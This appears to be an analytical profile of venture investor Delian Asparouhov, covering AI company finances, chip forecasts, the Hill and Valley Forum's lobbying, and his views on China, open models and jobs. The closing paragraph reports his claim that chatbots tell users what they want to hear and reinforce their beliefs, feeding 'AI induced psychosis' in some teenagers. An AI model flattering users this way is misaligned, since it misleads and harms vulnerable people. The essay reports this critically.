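Figures from late 2026 support Asparouhov on growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most of it came from metered token use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic's business therefore looks quite different from a consumer subscription business like ChatGPT. This doesn't refute Randle, though,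 because metered use can include Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code.

### Following a customer's dollar

On 14 August 2025 one of TBPN's hosts repeated an example from a group chat of how AI companies pay one another, which he thought was roughly true. In it, a customer pays an application company $1. The application company pays a foundation-model company $5, which pays a cloud company $7 for computing, and the cloud company pays a chip maker $13. Investors, or the companies' other businesses, have to cover the $12 shortfall.

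Asparouhov responded that the cash ends up with the owners of physical infrastructure. He named Nvidia, data-centre operators such as Microsoft and Oracle, and the energy companies that supply them, and said application companies capture none of it. This is compatible with his comments the next day about foundation-model companies, since a company can have the fastest-growing revenue and still pass most of it to suppliers.

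He also thought the spending could last longer than the railway and fibre-optic booms did. Railway and fibre companies needed revenue from their new networks to keep building, whereas Meta could pay for data centres with advertising revenue and Microsoft with revenue from its existing software. Foundation-model companies do not have an established business to fund their spending in this way.

The example exaggerates the losses in one respect. A cloud company buys chips once and rents them out for several years, so if it pays $13 for chips and collects $7 in the same year, it hasn't necessarily lost $6.

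By late 2026 the example, in which a model company spends $1.40 on computing for each dollar it receives, no longer described Anthropic. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and that more than half of the expenses were for computing and infrastructure. Those costs were therefore between 52 cents and $1.04 per dollar of revenue.

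Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. It returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, partly because it had bought expensive computing at short notice. Nolan reports that its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before.

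Asparouhov was still right about who profits most. Nvidia's net profit for its latest quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue, and Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres alone, 110% more than a year earlier. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November. That would cover about an eleventh of those commitments. Sales will have to pay for most of the rest, so much of Anthropic's future revenue will also go to hardware and infrastructure suppliers.

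His claim that application companies capture nothing is harder to check, since most are private and don't publish their margins. Falling model prices did help them to some extent. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which is small compared with revenue of $17 billion. This fits Randle's expectation that the best models would keep getting cheaper, but slowly.

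### The forecast about Intel and Nvidia

In early 2021 Asparouhov told The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast that within ten years new companies would probably overtake Intel in CPUs, the processors that run general programs, and Nvidia in GPUs, which do many calculations at once. He argued that both companies were reaching the physical limits of their technology, which would give start-ups an opening. He said he could name about five well-funded start-ups working on chips that use light.

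The forecast runs until about 2031, but so far it looks wrong about Nvidia. The company kept improving its products by designing chips specifically for AI and connecting many of them into one system, so limits on shrinking each chip mattered less than he expected. He was closer to right about Intel, which had weakened so much by August 2025 that the US government was considering taking a stake in it. But Intel lost ground mainly to established competitors such as AMD, not to start-ups with a new kind of chip.

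The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his later argument for hardware. In 2021 he thought a change in technology could displace even the strongest chip companies, but by 2025 Nvidia was his main example of how profitable a hardware monopoly is. If he was right in 2021 about how such companies lose their lead, difficult engineering protects a company only until someone finds a better design.

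## The Hill and Valley Forum and his public statements on AI

### A joke about Miami

Asparouhov first drew wide attention outside venture capital with a joke. In December 2020 he was furious about California's new ban on outdoor dining, and Keith Rabois had announced a few weeks earlier that he was moving to Miami. Asparouhov asked on Twitter, now X, what would happen if Silicon Valley moved there too, though he had no plans to move himself. The post was already spreading when Miami's mayor, Francis Suarez, shared it about 11 hours later and asked how he could help, a question venture investors constantly ask founders. Asparouhov told The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast that the mayor's reply made the post spread much more widely. Estate agents later thanked him for raising the value of their property.

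He also attacked Chesa Boudin, then San Francisco's district attorney, according to Newcomer's *Spaceman Explains to Earthman How Things Work (with Delian Asparouhov)* (2023), which describes him as having mellowed since. In 2024 he still defended having a divisive public persona, which he said puts off some founders and attracts others, according to *Twitter's Most Controversial VC Delian Asparouhov*. He regretted only that he had sometimes attacked people instead of ideas. His colleague Brian Singerman had taken him aside about his posts about six times in five years.

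More recently he has been a regular guest on TBPN. TBPN Digest, which summarises the show, lists 20 interviews with him between February 2025 and March 2026. Most were about space, defence and venture capital, and AI came up in passing. Many of his comments on AI are therefore quick answers to a host's questions, and he may not have thought them through as carefully as his case for hardware.

### From a dinner to a public forum

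The Hill and Valley Forum takes its name from Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley. Asparouhov founded it with Jacob Helberg and Christian Garrett, a partner at the venture firm 137 Ventures. Helberg, its most prominent lobbyist, had worked on policy at Google, and in 2021 he published *The Wires of War*, a book about technological conflict between democracies and authoritarian states such as China. He is married to Rabois, who attended the first dinner.

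The Forum probably began in 2022, though some accounts say 2023. Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a Washington Post report from May 2024, places the first dinner in the year after Helberg's book came out. Renbarger (2025), in *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus*, counts four years of events by spring 2025, which also suggests 2022. The later date probably comes from news coverage of the group around a dinner it held in March 2023, just before TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress.

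The first Hill and Valley dinner was meant to introduce lawmakers to start-ups that wanted to sell to the military, such as Anduril. The founders planned for 40 guests at four tables, according to Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"*. The Post reported that about 100 investors and lawmakers attended. Asparouhov remembered 12 or 13 elected officials being there, according to TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov on Hill & Valley Forum* (2025).

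The group then campaigned against TikTok, and the Post credits it with helping to draft and promote the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Forum held its first public event a week after President Biden signed the law. The speakers included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, and Donald Trump sent a video message.

By 30 April 2025, the Hill and Valley Forum had grown into a day-long event in a 450-seat theatre at the Capitol, with more than 40 speakers, including ten members of Congress, according to *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex* (Black, 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke there. Renbarger wrote that leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic supported much of the event's America-first programme and no longer mentioned the safety concerns their companies had once stressed.

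Helberg says new legislation comes out of the Forum every year (TBPN Digest, *Jacob Helberg on Hill and Valley's 10x growth*, 2025). Asparouhov has said that some bills began as sketches during its cocktail hour, because members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees rarely meet outside hearings. Organisers have an obvious reason to credit the Forum with legislation. The best-documented case is the TikTok law.

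### The July 2025 summit

On 23 July 2025 the Forum and the *All-In* podcast hosted "Winning the AI Race", a summit in Washington. President Trump signed three executive orders there. These are instructions to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke them.

"Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" speeds up environmental and other approvals for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" directs the Commerce Department to support packages of American chips, models and software for sale abroad.

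None of the orders requires AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. But the administration also published an action plan with more than 90 recommendations. One was that the government evaluate the most advanced systems for risks such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations briefing *Trump Announces U.S. Artificial Intelligence Plans* (2025).

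A week before the summit, Asparouhov told TBPN that the policies were the "brainchild" of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the White House head of science and technology. He said the Forum had put the summit together at short notice and could not have done it without the *All-In* hosts. He wanted the summit to show that companies and the government were both committed to winning the race.

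The Post had reported in May 2024 that Helberg and unnamed associates were drafting an order that would undo Biden's AI rules if Trump won. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order when he took office, but he had promised to do so during the campaign, so the group's draft may have made no difference. The Post did not say that Asparouhov worked on the draft.

### The March 2026 meeting

Helberg left to become an under secretary at the State Department, and the Forum hired its first full-time staff. Asparouhov previewed the next meeting in January 2026, saying he wanted it to produce legislation as well as recommendations and had timed it for a week when Congress was in session, according to TBPN Digest's *Hill & Valley Forum preview* (2026). The programme included nuclear power and the energy needs of AI.

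Munis (2026) reported in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* that AI dominated the meeting on 24 March and China came up in nearly every session. The main disagreement was over exports. Nvidia had recently won permission from the US and Chinese governments to sell advanced AI chips to China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, asked executives to accept "some minor constraints" and keep American technology away from rivals. Senator Jim Banks was sponsoring a bill that would make chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers first and obtain a licence to export them to certain countries. Lawmakers at the Forum were therefore asking for rules on who gets AI companies' technology. These rules would do little about a dangerous model built and used in America.

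### Investors' interests and hawkishness on China

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Post that the group talks about grave threats from AI when it really wants the government to buy its products and otherwise leave it alone. Asparouhov's plans for the 2025 Forum lend this some support. He was going to discuss AI in healthcare with Vinod Khosla, and cited Sword Health, a company both their firms had invested in, as a model that government health programmes could pay for. He was moderating a session on space, where NASA would be asked to move money from its own large rocket to commercial launch companies. He also said it would be good for the country if federal agencies used Ramp, another Founders Fund investment, to control their spending.

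Lawmakers cannot treat him as a neutral adviser on any of these, and Founders Fund has also sponsored the Forum's dinner. He may still be right about all of them, and Ramp could well save the government money.

Helberg answered that companies profited from making weapons in the Second World War and that the whole country benefited even more. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks profit alone discredits a policy. But it depends on there being an emergency comparable to that war, and it doesn't help a lawmaker decide whether a particular contract is worth the money.

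The other common criticism is that the Forum encourages hostility to China. Black wrote that it began as a way to connect technology companies with the defence sector and became a campaign against a Chinese threat. She thought the anxiety might be sincere, but that it was leading to a militarised economy and less interest in diplomacy and trade. At the 2025 meeting, the investor Joshua Kushner urged the audience to treat the moment as "an absolute crisis" even though America was ahead. Renbarger noted that Bill Gurley, one of the few prominent investors with a different view of China, was absent, and that a defence official on a panel with Asparouhov mocked Gurley's firm for backing a Chinese AI start-up.

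The founders say the Forum exists because Washington and Silicon Valley distrusted each other. Helberg told Axios that Washington saw technology companies as detached from the national interest, while much of Silicon Valley saw Washington as a nuisance. He called the Forum a "Rosetta Stone" between them. As an example of the rift, Asparouhov cited Google's 2018 decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. He wants a channel between the two sides that survives a change of government. By his figures, about 85% of Silicon Valley's political donations in 2024 went to Democrats, so he thinks neither party can be allowed to capture the channel.

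The distrust was real, and senators from both parties have attended. But the answer does not address who is missing. The past speakers and guests named on the Hill & Valley Forum's website are mostly executives, investors and politicians. *Why We're Here*, on the same website, calls for a "neutral, credible forum", but a 2026 press release from the group describes it as an alliance of "technology accelerationists", people who want technology to advance faster. The forum can therefore be neutral between Democrats and Republicans and still take a side on how fast AI should advance.

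### China and open models

Asparouhov's case for competing with China is largely about influence. In April 2025 he argued that if America builds too little AI infrastructure, people in poorer countries who can't afford ChatGPT will use Chinese models by default, and China will influence what those models will discuss. He also thought the government's antitrust case against Meta was a distraction at a time when America needed its largest AI companies to compete.

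People who fear AI reply that the race is dangerous in itself, because each side has a reason to cut corners on safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). If he is even roughly right, whether anyone can control the most powerful systems matters more than which country builds them first. In an interview that TBPN (2026) quoted that January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

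Hassabis's condition is hard to meet, and a country that stopped alone might lose the influence Asparouhov wants to keep. But a user in a poorer country who can't afford ChatGPT needs a cheap model that works well enough, which need not be the most powerful in the world. America could compete for those users while negotiating limits on the most advanced systems, so Asparouhov's argument about influence does not by itself rule out such limits.

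He was more doubtful about other countries' national AI programmes. On 16 July 2025 he told TBPN that Mistral, the French company that set out to rival OpenAI, had become an "anointed French Palantir". He meant that the French government steered large companies towards Mistral for help adopting AI. He thought this could be a good business but did little to advance the technology. Mistral's defenders could answer that a government may care more about having a supplier it can rely on than about having the best model.

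TBPN Digest's summary of the interview also credits Asparouhov with arguing that a national data centre gives a country little control if its citizens all use ChatGPT, but the transcript shows that one of the hosts said this. Asparouhov replied that open models were the exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the model. Asparouhov pointed out that DeepSeek's open model would not acknowledge the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square. If thousands of developers build on it, he said, a Chinese AI ends up "speaking through all these various applications".

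This is a good argument about defaults, because most developers will use a model as they find it. But they can also change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. The same freedom worries people who fear AI, since users can train away an open model's safeguards and its developer can't take the weights back. The same is true of the American open models that Asparouhov would presumably prefer developers to use.

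### Data centres and jobs

The main request of the panel he planned to moderate in April 2025 was for the government to relax environmental permitting and land-use rules that slow construction of data centres and power plants. For the July summit he emphasised what he called "physical" AI, meaning chips, energy, factories and industrial robots. This fits his belief that the owners of physical infrastructure keep most of the money in AI.

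He has a point that permits can delay a project by years, but they were not the only obstacle. In January 2025 the administration promised faster permits for Stargate, a data-centre venture in which OpenAI and its partners planned to invest $100 billion immediately. By July it had not completed a deal for a single data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CFR cites. Environmental rules also protect the people who live near a power plant. For anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control, building data centres more quickly makes the problem worse.

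In July 2025 Asparouhov said that the steam engine, the internet and mobile phones had each destroyed some jobs and created more, and that AI would do the same. He said some customer-service workers would lose their jobs, while data centres, chip factories and energy projects would need more people.

Four years earlier, in early 2021, he had made a very different prediction on The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast. Asked for an important truth that few people accept, he said society would eventually need only about 5% of people to do productive work, such as research, innovation and deciding how to use resources. Everyone else could make music, act or play video games, supported by something like a universal basic income. He thought this was 10 to 15 years away, or between 2031 and 2036. He called this world "somewhat dystopian" but acceptable to live in.

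He cited rising American household incomes and cheaper technology as evidence. Neither trend shows that machines will soon be able to do 95% of people's jobs. Higher incomes also leave open who would pay for the basic income. The 5% and the owners of the machines would have to agree to share what they produced, or governments would have to make them.

He worried more about purpose than money. He thought people with more wealth and free time but no structure were drifting into conspiracy theories such as QAnon, and he expected more of this. He proposed creating artificial structures, such as gaming tournaments or an audience on TikTok, to give people a reason to get up in the morning.

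Both forecasts could come true if AI creates jobs for a few years and then removes most of them. He did not connect them this way in July 2025, when he was promoting an event meant to show AI's economic benefits. His 2021 forecast is the best argument against his later one. Earlier machines created new work because people could still do many things that machines couldn't. If AI and robots can also do the new jobs, the history of the steam engine is a poor guide to how AI will affect employment.

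### AI doomers, extinction risk and safety laws

Asparouhov has no known dated statement dismissing "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He also has no known statement on how likely he thinks extinction is, whether he supports laws that require safety testing, or whether he believes AI companies' claims about safety. He may have written about these topics on X, where he has posted for years. None of the titles of his 20 TBPN interviews mentions them.

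Other people made some remarks that could be mistaken for Asparouhov's. At the 2026 Forum, Munis reported, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called doomerism about mass unemployment an example of a "pathology" in AI companies. Lucas Swisher, an investor at Coatue, talked about AI doomers and AI optimists on the TBPN episode of 16 July 2025, just after Asparouhov's appearance.

Asparouhov calls his own group accelerationist, which suggests that he would oppose slowing AI down. The label is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is, because some people believe AI is very dangerous and still want America to build it first.

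His views on regulation in general are clearer. In the same July 2025 interview he praised an Eastern European company that expected to turn a building site into a working office in three and a half weeks, helped by officials who did not interfere. He contrasted it with a French robotics company that he said had closed because it could not afford the severance pay needed to cut its staff. But he expected American regulators to start reviewing deals in which a large company hires away an AI start-up's leaders and leaves the rest behind, and did not object. These examples concern building permits, labour law and competition, and his dispute with the FAA concerned a spacecraft. Someone could want lighter rules in all these areas and still want strict tests for an AI system that might help make a biological weapon.

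Asparouhov came closest to warning about AI itself at the end of that interview, after a host joked about AI companions. He said there would be more and more "AI induced psychosis", because a chatbot tells people what they want to hear and its feedback reinforces what they already believe. He said this was already happening to some teenagers, but did not propose a remedy.
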